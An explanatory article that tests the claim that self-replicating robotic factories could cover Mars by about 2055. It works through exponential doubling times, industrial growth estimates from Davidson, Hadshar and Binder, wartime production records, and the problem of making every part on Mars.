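# Could self-replicating robots cover Mars within decades? Factory doubling times and physical limits

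## What is the estimate that robots could cover Mars by the 2050s?

Self-replicating machines can build copies of themselves from raw materials. They interest space planners because launching mass from Earth is expensive, and only the first factory would have to make the trip. In 1980 a group of academics and NASA engineers met at the University of Santa Clara in California and envisioned robotic factories that would cover the Moon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Will Pave the Way to Mars*. *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators* (Ellery and Muscatello, 2020) suggested landing one self-replicating machine on Mars before the first astronauts, to reduce the cost and risk of their mission.

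One estimate, which a reader posted under an online scenario about the future of AI, is that a single square mile of factories could grow to cover all of Mars in about 25 years. The arithmetic is easy to check. Nearly all the difficulty is in judging whether the factories could double in a year, as the estimate assumes.

### The scenario's claim

The scenario is *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025). Its author, who writes as L Rudolf L, first published it in three parts on the blog No Set Gauge, then posted the whole on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, on 17 February 2025. It narrates fifteen years as if they had already happened, and deliberately makes concrete guesses where a forecaster might have preferred to describe trends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* counts it among the forerunners of AI 2027, another detailed scenario.

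In the story, companies ship about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, and in the most advanced factories robots already do all the work of making robots. By the end of 2037, American and Chinese "self-propagating robotics factories" are spreading across Mars, on course to cover all of it by 2055, and have begun to send probes to the other planets. Nuclear rockets can fly outside the cheap launch window that opens about once every two years, but at a much higher cost per tonne. The two countries fire high-speed weapons at each other's uninhabited Martian sites, then call the attack off when their AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system.

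The Moon gets less attention in the story, where it has large bases at its poles but lacks carbon, nitrogen and various metals. One reader objected that robots would go to the Moon first because it is close and has plenty of power. L Rudolf L replied "Maybe!" and said the point about missing elements was a vague impression from Claude, an AI model. So the choice of Mars rests on fairly light research. The date may too, since *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* gives no figure for the area the factories cover in 2037 or for their doubling time.

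### The comment's arithmetic

A comment under the scenario tried to supply those figures with what it called a "BOTEC", a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It has four steps:

1. The surface of Mars measures 55 million square miles, which is close to the area of all the dry land on Earth.
2. The United States and China ship enough robotic factory equipment to cover one square mile.
3. The factories double in about a year.
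4. After 25 doublings, and so after about 25 years, they cover basically the whole surface.

For the third step, the commenter wrote "Can a robotic factory double in about a year? Yeah totally", and pointed to Tesla's car factories of the 2020s. The commenter said these took about a year to build and produced about their own weight in material, and concluded that 2055 was a reasonable estimate for technology a bit better than today's.

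The calculation assumes exponential growth, in which a stock grows in proportion to its size. If each factory builds one more factory a year, a thousand factories build a thousand more. The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate per year, so a stock that starts at N₀ reaches N₀ × e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which makes the doubling time 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. A stock that doubles every year has a growth rate of 69%. The rate is below 100% because machines built early in the year start building others before the year ends.

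Growth of this kind covers little of the planet for most of its course. Starting from one square mile and doubling yearly, the factories occupy 1,024 square miles after ten years. After sixteen years they occupy 65,536, still only about a thousandth of Mars. After twenty years, 98% of the planet is still bare, and the factories need six more years to cover it.

The comment is slightly off at the end. Twenty-five doublings multiply the seed, meaning the equipment landed before local growth begins, by about 33.6 million. A seed covering one square mile would therefore grow to cover 61% of the surface. A twenty-sixth doubling would bring the total to 67 million square miles, more than Mars has. Covering the planet exactly takes 25.7 doublings. The difference is less than a year, which hardly matters for a rough estimate.

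The dates are a bigger problem. If factories covered one square mile of Mars at the end of 2037 and doubled every year, they would cover the planet in 2063. To finish before 2060, they would need that first square mile by early 2034. To meet the scenario's date of 2055, they would need it in 2029, two years before general-purpose robots sell in the millions in the scenario. The factories could also meet the 2055 date if they already covered about 210 square miles by the end of 2037, a square between 14 and 15 miles on a side, or if they doubled about every eight months. Either would fit the scenario, but the comment assumes neither, so its 25-year estimate leads to 2055 only with an early start.

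The scenario's figures for Earth suggest that its author had faster growth in mind. Robots there do the work of about 1 billion people in 2035 and 4.5 trillion in 2040, a 4,500-fold increase, which means doubling about every five months. At that pace, factories covering one square mile of Mars would cover the whole planet in ten to eleven years. The comparison is loose, because the scenario measures labour rather than factory area, and part of the increase would come from better robots. Still, 2055 looks cautious compared with the rest of the scenario.

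### Why the doubling time matters more than the seed

If the doubling time stays constant, the time needed to cover Mars is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The table gives this time for a seed of one square mile, which needs 26 doublings, and for a seed about a thousand times smaller, which needs 36.

| Doubling time | Growth rate g (per year) | From one square mile (26 doublings) | From a thousandth of a square mile (36 doublings) |
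|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.35 | 52 years | 72 years |
| One year | 0.69 | 26 years | 36 years |
| One month | 8.3 | 2 years 2 months | 3 years |
| One week | 36 | 6 months | 8 months |
| One day | 253 | 26 days | 36 days |

A thousandth of a square mile is about 2,600 square metres, well under half a football pitch. Shrinking the seed to that size adds only ten doublings, because ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024. At one doubling a year, that adds a decade, which is a significant delay if the target is the 2050s. The doubling time has a much larger effect. Cutting it from a year to six months saves thirteen years. To save as much time by landing more equipment, the two countries would have to ship more than 8,000 square miles of factories.

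The size of the target matters little for the same reason. In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, kokotajlod made a similar estimate for taking apart the planet Mercury. (This is the username of Daniel Kokotajlo, founder and executive director of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation, according to 80,000 Hours.) He estimated that a colony of 10⁹ kilograms that doubled every month could match Mercury's mass of 10²³ kilograms in about four years. The arithmetic is correct, since growing by fourteen orders of magnitude takes between 46 and 47 doublings. Consuming all of Mercury therefore takes less than twice as many doublings as covering the surface of Mars. Kokotajlo added that he was ignoring constraints such as getting rid of heat, and the Mars comment also leaves out such limits.

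An error in the doubling time, by contrast, changes the answer in proportion. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, notes that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double. At that pace Mars would take 156 years, more than a century longer than with the commenter's guess of one year. The same analysis does tentatively support that guess, putting the doubling time of self-replicating robots at around a year, given today's physical technology and abundant AI labour.

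### What it is that doubles

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make every machine in the set. Diggers bring ore to a smelter, the smelter supplies metal to machine tools, the tools cut parts, and robot arms assemble the parts into more diggers, smelters, tools and arms. No single machine in this group can copy itself, and the estimate doesn't require one that can, although most popular accounts describe a robot that builds a second robot. The idea of machines reproducing collectively is about a century old. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas in early twentieth-century culture, finds it in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920.

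Under this definition, the set can double only as fast as its slowest necessary member. If robot arms could double every month but smelters took a year, the arms would soon run out of metal, and the whole system would end up doubling once a year. Showing that one kind of robot can quickly build its own kind would therefore be only weak evidence of how fast robots could spread across Mars. If the set cannot make some part at all, its growth depends on shipments of that part from Earth.

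Industry still relies on people to repair, inspect and improvise at many points in this loop, and it is an open question when machines could manage without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. The Mars estimate assumes something close to Cotra's view, since its factories have no human staff.

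### What "cover" could mean

In the scenario, factories cover the entire planet, and the comment starts from enough equipment to cover one square mile. Read literally, the comment describes machines standing side by side over an area as large as Earth's continents. But people might also call Mars covered if thin solar panels stretched across it, with factories only where ore and ice were nearby. The two versions might look much alike from orbit, but the second would contain much less machinery.

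The surface of Mars is about 142 trillion square metres, so each additional kilogram of average mass per square metre means another 142 billion tonnes of equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that the panels and scattered factories average a hundredth of the mass per square metre of packed factory floor. A seed of one dense square mile would then need 19 doublings of its mass to cover Mars thinly, and nearly 26 to cover it densely. With annual doubling from the end of 2037, thin coverage would arrive in about 2057 and dense coverage in 2063, so whether the machines finish in the 2050s in this example depends on what "cover" means.

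Neither text makes clear which meaning is intended. The thin version seems more natural for a solar-powered industry, because panels need open ground and factory roofs would compete for it. It may also be enough for the story's motive, a land-grab between two states, since a state can hold ground without filling it with machine tools. Partial coverage changes the date less than one might expect, because covering a tenth of the planet takes only three to four fewer doublings than covering all of it.

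### The disagreement behind the estimate

The commenter's 25-year figure assumed technology slightly better than today's. The commenter thought technology near the physical limits would be comparable to grass or algae, which double in a week or less. In the table, a doubling time of one week shortens the process from 26 years to six months. The commenter thought the timeline depends mainly on whether progress peters out around human level or vastly superhuman AI invents vastly superhuman industrial technology. The commenter expected the second outcome by 2040, and so expected machines to cover Mars well before 2055.

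Even the slower branch assumes that someone automates physical work from end to end. This may not require superhuman AI. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do human cognitive work could fully automate physical production with no further new technology. The faster branch needs inventions that nobody can yet describe.

L Rudolf L expects AI to advance beyond human level. When another reader complained that progress in the scenario seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030, L Rudolf L replied that the AIs keep getting smarter but still have to run expensive experiments, and that by then raw intelligence is no longer the bottleneck. In an answer published on L Rudolf L's page of collected comments and replies, Kokotajlo agreed that superintelligence would meet bottlenecks but disagreed about how much they would slow it down. He expected a robotic economy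 comparable to grass within "something like a year or two", whereas he understood L Rudolf L to expect doubling times of around one year for decades. He added that there was a lot of uncertainty and that he was not confident.

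## How fast can factories built with today's technology copy themselves?

The commenter's evidence for yearly doubling was that Tesla's car factories took about a year to build and produced about their own weight in material. Both claims are roughly right, but the factories on Mars would have to make more factories instead of cars.

### Does a car factory make its own weight in a year?

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put the time from groundbreaking to the first trial cars at eight months. The two figures may both be right, since a finished building still needs working production lines. Shanghai was quick even for China,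 where Denain and Rivière found that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries they take more than two years.

The claim about weight is harder to check, but it can be roughly tested using floor area. By Denain and Rivière's figures, car factories make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot of floor, or about one per square metre. If a car weighs 1.8 tonnes, each square metre produces about 1.9 tonnes of cars a year. The factory therefore makes its own weight in a year if its building and machinery average less than 1.9 tonnes per square metre. A concrete floor 30 centimetres thick weighs about 0.7 tonnes per square metre, which leaves 1.2 tonnes for the foundations, walls, roof, presses and robots. The car's weight and the floor's thickness are assumed round numbers, and a plant with deep foundations might weigh more than it produces in a year, but the commenter's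 claim looks plausible.

This is very weak evidence about how fast a factory could copy itself, because a car factory doesn't make most of what it is built from. It buys in steel, aluminium, chips and thousands of finished parts, then shapes, paints and assembles them. The steel comes from a mill that needs a mine and a power station. The factory's presses and machine tools come from other factories, which have suppliers of their own. Tesla's Shanghai plant, left to run for a year, would produce many cars but could not produce a second plant.

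A self-replicating system would include all those suppliers, so their weight counts too. Suppose, for illustration, that the mines, mills, chip plants and power stations that supply a car factory together weigh three times as much as the factory. The whole system would then take four years to produce its own weight, even though the factory takes only one year to produce its own.

### Comparing capital with value added

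One way to allow for suppliers is to count only the value that a factory adds, which is its sales minus the cost of the materials and parts it buys. A factory that sells $10 billion of cars a year and buys $8 billion of parts adds $2 billion a year. If its buildings and machines cost $4 billion, it needs two years to add that much value, although its sales reach $4 billion in about five months.

An appendix to *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, May 2025) makes this comparison for all of American manufacturing. It divides the value of the sector's physical capital, $5.4 trillion, by the value the sector added in 2022, $2.6 trillion. At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to add as much value as its physical capital is worth. (The paper's summary table inverts the fraction, but its worked examples use it correctly.)

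Davidson and Hadshar give both amounts in billions of dollars, but they must mean trillions. Manufacturing value added was already $1.97 trillion in 2013, according to the table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* in the Economic Report of the President (2025). The news site Opportimes (2026), citing the Commerce Department, puts it at $2.65 trillion for 2022. *U.S. Production*, from the American standards agency NIST, gives $2.4 trillion for 2025, which is lower partly because it removes inflation since 2017. None of these sources gives the capital stock, but that must be in trillions too, because $5.4 billion of buildings and machines could hardly add $2.6 trillion of value in a year. The error doesn't affect the ratio between the two amounts.

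The sector takes two years to produce its own value, but its stock would double sooner because new machines start producing before the two years are up. Value added of 2.6 on capital of 5.4 allows growth of 48% a year, which would double the stock in about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital wore out and had to be replaced each year, growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would lengthen to about 22 months, close to the simple estimate of two years.

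Davidson and Hadshar then shortened the doubling time to about one year or less. They thought the time needed to build factories would lengthen it slightly, and the cost of labour, roughly half of the total cost, would lengthen it further. But they expected the gain from running automated factories day and night to outweigh the labour cost. The largest adjustment was for better management by superhumanly smart AI, which they judged could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They cited studies in which the best workers produced up to twice as much as the average and the best firms about three times as much.

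That last adjustment looks generous, because a firm may outperform its rivals thanks to its location or its prices, which no manager can copy across a whole industry. Binder, who examined similar data later in his series, counted only about a third of the gap between plants as something AI could close. The estimate also leaves out capital outside manufacturing. Machines that copy themselves need mines, building firms and power stations, and power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of output.

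### How soon would a humanoid robot pay for itself?

As a cross-check, Davidson and Hadshar imagined that humanoid robots suddenly became available tomorrow, able to do any physical task as well as a person and with plenty of AI to direct them. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assumed that a robot would do three times as much work because it never stopped, and that its output would double again because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

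*The AI Industrial Explosion* has a similar calculation with a cheaper robot. Binder valued the robot's labour at $30 an hour around the clock, or about $260,000 a year, and assumed that mass production would cut the robot's cost to $30,000. On those assumptions, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

Neither figure is a doubling time for industry, and Davidson and Hadshar explain why theirs is too short. The price of a robot includes a charge for the factory that made it, which the manufacturer might spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories has to double too, and the manufacturer must recover the cost of the new factories in one year instead of ten, which multiplies the factory charge in each robot's price by ten. Builders would also charge far more to finish a factory in weeks than in a year or two, if they could do it at all. Davidson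 and Hadshar thought these extra costs would become small at a doubling time of about two years, so they raised their estimate to one or two years. They then lowered it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of today's robot prices.

They rightly gave this method less weight than the comparison of capital with value added, because a robot earns $240,000 a year only while human wages set the price of its work. Once robots are plentiful, an hour of labour will be worth far less, so a robot will take longer to earn back its price even though it builds things as quickly as before. The calculation does show that investors would want as many robots as they could get, at least at first.

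*The Industrial Explosion* describes itself as a rough research note. Its main text and both calculations point to a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". If the doubling time were three years, covering Mars from one square mile would take 78 years instead of 26.

### An economy that reinvests everything

Binder's method tries to count every industry a factory depends on. It uses input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

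From these tables Binder computed the von Neumann growth rate, which takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann. It is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. An economy with only two industries shows how this works. The numbers are invented:

- A steelworks with 100 tonnes of machinery makes 100 tonnes of steel a year.
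- A machine shop with 50 tonnes of machinery turns that steel into 100 tonnes of new machinery a year.
- A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

The machine shop makes twice its own weight every year, which is better than the commenter claimed for Tesla. But it can't run without steel from the steelworks. The two plants together need 150 tonnes of machinery to make 100 tonnes a year, and 15 of those only replace what wears out. The remaining 85 tonnes allow a growth rate of 85/150, or 0.57 a year. The economy therefore doubles in about 1.2 years, although the machine shop on its own seemed able to double in a few months.

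The factory keeps up this pace only if two tonnes of new machinery go to the steelworks for every tonne that goes to the machine shop. If it started with 50 tonnes in the steelworks and 100 in the shop, instead of the reverse, it would have the same amount of machinery but make half as much steel, so at first it would build new machinery at half the rate.

Now suppose that the two plants also need a power station containing 75 tonnes of equipment. The economy then needs 225 tonnes of equipment to make 100 tonnes a year. After replacing what wears out, it grows at 0.34 a year and takes two years to double, even though the steelworks and the machine shop work as well as before. An industry that needs a lot of equipment, such as electricity, can therefore slow the growth of the whole economy.

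Binder's calculation does the same thing with 398 industries. The output of each industry has three uses in it: other industries use some of it up, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest adds new capacity. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the yearly output of every industry, A holds the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods it needs for replacements, K the capital it needs, and g is the growth rate. There is no term for households, because all output goes back into production. Only one growth rate and one mix of industries make the equation balance with every industry producing something and all of them growing together. That growth rate is the answer.

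### How fast Binder's economy grows

*The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with free labour and then adds costs one at a time, so each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it. The table gives the annual growth rate, g, for three ways of running the plants, with the doubling time in brackets. Where Binder does not state the doubling time, it is calculated as 0.693/g.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Staffed day and night, as in wartime | Running every hour of the week |
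|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Some output going to consumers | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

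The wartime column includes time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, while the last column assumes no stoppages. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two, which means a doubling time of 9 to 14 months when every cost except consumption is included. The commenter's guess of one year is near the middle of that range. Factories that started from one square mile of Mars and doubled at these rates would cover the planet in 19 to 31 years.

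Consumption would probably slow growth less on Mars than on Earth. Binder calculates in AI Frontiers that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, but uninhabited factories could reinvest more because they have nobody to feed or house. Their owners on Earth might eventually want a return, but in a race for territory they would do better to delay taking it.

If the American economy grew at its maximum rate, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Making robots would take up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Most of the work would go into buildings, metals and machines, which is why the economy would need a year to double even though a robot can pay for itself in six weeks.

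The second row assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and enough computing power to match a human brain. Estimates of how much computing power that takes span four orders of magnitude. If the body and the computing both cost ten times as much, growth in the wartime column falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Over the 26 doublings needed to cover Mars, the difference adds up to 16 years. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase would not have a significant effect, which is reasonable for an economy that now takes decades to double.

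Other uncertainties matter less. Poorer ores would slow growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, because metal mining uses a small part of the economy's capital. If machines wore out in proportion to their use instead of their age, growth rates would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the wartime column and 9 in the last column. Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation for other advanced economies and got similar results.

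However, these economies are all on Earth, so the tables omit anything that industry here gets for free, such as oxygen from the air and cooling water from rivers. A furnace on Mars would need extra equipment to supply both, and that equipment would slow growth as the power station does in the two-industry example. Growth would also be slower without fossil fuels, which Binder's main calculation includes.

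### What construction lags cost

The commenter's year of building time does not translate directly into a year of doubling time. A factory under construction produces nothing, but it ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing more steel and machinery elsewhere. The faster the economy is growing, the more production it loses during construction.

Suppose that a stock of machinery K would grow at rate a if new machinery started work at once. With a construction lag of L years, the machinery that starts work today came from the smaller stock of L years ago:

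dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, then L years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting this gives

g = a × e^(−gL)

The growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, so the simplest way to solve it is to try values until the two sides agree. The table shows this for a lag-free rate of 0.8 a year, which is close to Binder's result for plants on wartime shifts.

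| Construction lag | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| Three months | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| One year | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months |

Even a two-year lag only roughly doubles the doubling time. The lag in the formula is also shorter than the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. The concrete in the foundations may be poured six months before the factory opens, while the last machines are installed only a few days before. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore counts the average lag as about half the construction time. A factory built in six months, as Shanghai roughly was, has a lag of three months, and one built in two years, as is common in the West, has a lag of one year.

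Binder treats buildings and equipment separately, with average lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. A six-month lag implies about a year of construction, which is longer than Tesla took in Shanghai. Because buildings make up only about half of the capital, a long lag for buildings alone slows growth less than the table suggests. With a two-year lag for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the economy in his model still grows at a rate of 0.48 a year.

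Lags would matter much more to a faster industry. If better technology raised the lag-free rate tenfold, from 0.8 to 8 a year, industry would double every month with no lag, in about two and a half months with a three-month lag, and in about eight months with a two-year lag. Doubling times of weeks would therefore require machines that could build a factory in days.

### Methods that suit robots better

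All of these results assume that robots take over American factories and run them just as people did in 2017. As Binder points out in AI Frontiers, firms designed those factories around human workers and wages. He later estimated how fast an automated economy would grow if it could choose freely among existing methods and those industry used in the past. His central range for the growth rate was 1 to 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months. At that pace, factories would spread from one square mile to the whole of Mars in about 9 to 17 years.

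Binder is most confident about the savings from removing things that exist only because the workers are human, such as offices and payroll departments. These savings alone bring the growth rate to about 0.88 a year with fast construction. An automated economy could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it will be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. He adds smaller gains from bringing average plants closer to the best ones and from using more labour and less capital.

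Binder calculated from old input-output tables that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Since then, firms have replaced workers with machines, which made each worker more productive but required more capital for each tonne of steel. With cheap robot labour, the older steel mill with many workers and few machines becomes the better choice. When Binder's model could draw on methods from several years and included most of the other savings, the growth rate reached between 1.7 and 1.8.

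The upper end of this range needs some caution. Economists have measured how firms substitute between machines and workers when wages change slightly, and Binder extends those measurements to labour that costs about 8% of what it does now. The comparison with 1947 also covers only 97 of the 398 industries, because most goods have changed too much to compare. Some of the savings would come automatically on Mars, since nobody would build offices there. Cheap, short-lived machines seem riskier there, because replacement parts might have to come from Earth.

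### What factories have managed so far

No country has ever doubled its whole industrial base in a year, so the real-world evidence covers single products. Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast yearly production had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
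| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The striking growth figure for humanoid robots is unreliable. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because few can do useful work yet. Robotic arms, which already do much of the welding and assembly in factories, are growing the slowest of all.

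Demand would change if robots could do most manual jobs, so Denain and Rivière looked at products that countries suddenly needed in wartime. The last column gives doubling times calculated from their growth figures.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
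| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones, worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

Tank production in the United States doubled faster than Binder's economy would, because the Americans converted car factories and took steel, tools and workers from an economy that was growing far more slowly. A tank factory in 1942 was like the machine shop in the two-industry example, with a large steelworks already next door. The wartime cases show that people can organise growth at this pace for several years, but not that mines, power stations and toolmakers could all keep up with it.

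Denain and Rivière's figures also suggest that robot assembly would be a small part of a self-replicating industry. They expect a humanoid factory to make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, so one square mile of assembly floor would produce 2.5 million robots a year. That density is a projection based on 60% of the 10,000 robots a year that the American company Agility hopes to make at its RoboFab plant, which now makes between 150 and 500. A one-square-mile seed filled with assembly lines could keep making robots at the projected rate only as long as someone else supplied the parts.

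The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough suitable gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if they were used for nothing else. Denain and Rivière think that supply could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, companies ship 40 million humanoids in 2033. To reach that number, production would have to double every 10 to 15 months after 2030, which is about as fast as Binder's ceilings allow.

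These projections assume that people build and run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots helping to make more robots, although they expect this to speed up production after the first few waves. Their figures are therefore a guide to how quickly the first robots could arrive, while Binder's are a guide to how quickly industry could grow once robots do all the work.

### Objections to doubling in a year

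Actual growth could be slower than the maximum rate. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the reader who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This seems right. Governments might forbid it, for instance. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that some country would eventually allow it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owners very rich. That is a reasonable guess about politics, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

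Another objection is that an existing economy cannot start growing at its maximum rate straight away, because it has too many shops and houses and too few machine tools. Binder agrees. In his model of the transition, electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again, while robot production would climb from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Designers of a Martian seed could avoid the problem by choosing the right mix of machines before launch, but those machines would have to come from Earth, which would still be going through the transition. In the scenario, six years pass between the first year in which general-purpose robots sell in the millions and the end of 2037, when factories are spreading across Mars. On Binder's figures, that is just long enough for Earth's electricity supply to double twice, if full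 automation comes at the start of the period.

Some of Binder's readers expected computer chips to be the bottleneck, because chip plants are very complex and take years to expand. He replied that chips would be a small part of the economy's capital even on pessimistic assumptions, and that the industry could compensate for long delays by building more capacity. He also admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that a larger sector of his tables might hide a bottleneck. The model could miss one because its tables measure goods in dollars and it assumes that spending more on chip plants always produces more chips. In practice, a plant may be held up by the lack of one machine that hardly anyone knows how to make. Older kinds of chip are easier to produce and might be good enough for factory robots, though even these would be hard to make on Mars.

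For Mars, the most important objection is that robots cannot do some tasks. Binder answers in AI Frontiers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have found a way to automate those too. This is a good answer for Earth, but growing twentyfold takes only four or five doublings, and covering Mars would take about 26. Mars would also have no displaced workers to do the remaining tasks. Engineers on Earth could guide a robot through an unfamiliar repair, but each instruction would take 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and a thousand factories would need a thousand times as many engineers as one.

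## What must be shipped from Earth, and can the rest be made on Mars?

To estimate growth rates, Binder assumes that some industry on the same planet makes every part. On Mars, that would be true only if the factories could make everything themselves. A car factory on Earth can order a bearing and receive it the next day, but a factory on Mars that couldn't make its own bearings would have to wait for a ship, and ships can make the trip without using much more fuel only about once every 26 months.

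### What closure measures

Closure is the share of a system's own parts, by mass, that it can make from local materials. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA meeting, uses the word more broadly, so that a closed factory must also provide all its own assembly techniques.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a part. John von Neumann imagined a machine that copied itself by picking components out of a sea of spares. Freitas and Gilbreath pointed out that somebody has to make those components first. In their most extreme example, a robot duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot, so its closure is close to zero.

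If closure is c, each tonne of imports is enough for 1/(1 − c) tonnes of new machinery. That is 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 100 tonnes at 99%, and 10,000 tonnes at 99.99%. Unless closure reaches 100%, the machines can keep doubling only if shipments keep doubling too.

A factory can also depend on an import that makes up very little of its mass. According to a supply list published by the National Space Society, a proposed factory in space would need 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and about 4,900 tons, or 3% of the total, from Earth. Most of the material from Earth is parts for klystrons, which are tubes that produce microwaves, but it also includes 21 tons of dopants, the trace elements that give silicon the electrical properties a solar cell needs. Without the dopants, the factory could not turn any of its 27,000 tons of lunar silicon into working cells.

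### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Most of a factory's mass is in frames, floors, pipes and tanks, which are fairly easy to make from steel, concrete and glass. The remaining few per cent includes bearings, lubricants, catalysts, cutting tools and computer chips. Each of these needs unusual materials or very precise machines, and those machines also contain parts that are hard to make.

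Precise bearings are hard to make with a 3D printer. Ellery and Muscatello, who proposed landing a self-replicating machine ahead of the first astronauts, put the surface roughness of 3D-printed metal at 30 to 50 micrometres. The balls in a good bearing must be round to less than one micrometre, so a printed ball would need careful grinding, and the grinding machine itself needs precise bearings. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, the Canadian engineer Alex Ellery describes a motor his team built from printed plastic parts. The coarse layers caused too much friction, so the team made the next version from aluminium and steel.

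Most lubricants on Earth come from petroleum. On Mars, Ellery and Muscatello would make silicone oil instead. They would turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methanol, combine the methanol with hydrochloric acid to make chloromethane, react that with silicon, and add water. In Ellery's lunar version of this recipe, the reaction with silicon needs a copper catalyst, but Ellery and Muscatello leave copper out of their Martian factory because they assume copper ores are hard to reach. The factory would still need a source of copper, though only for a small amount, since a catalyst can be reused many times.

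Cutting tools have a similar problem. One tool steel that Ellery and Muscatello list contains tungsten, molybdenum, chromium and vanadium. They would do without most of these metals and get tungsten from nickel-iron meteorites, which they believe are common on the Martian surface. They concede that some drilling may be necessary and that a single supply network might have to serve all the machines.

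A cruder material will often do, but it makes the machine heavier or less efficient. To avoid mining copper, Ellery and Muscatello would make wires from nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. By their figures, nickel conducts electricity 40% as well as aluminium. A nickel wire needs two and a half times the cross-section of an aluminium wire to match its resistance, and because nickel is also denser, it weighs about eight times as much. Substitutions like this raise closure, but they also increase the amount of material the factory must process for each copy.

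Some substitutes are slow to make. Ellery and Muscatello would grow quartz crystals for sensors and radios, which takes 40 to 80 days at high temperature and pressure. Factories that doubled every year could easily allow for that delay, but if they doubled every week, they would have to start growing crystals for several hundred times as many machines as they had.

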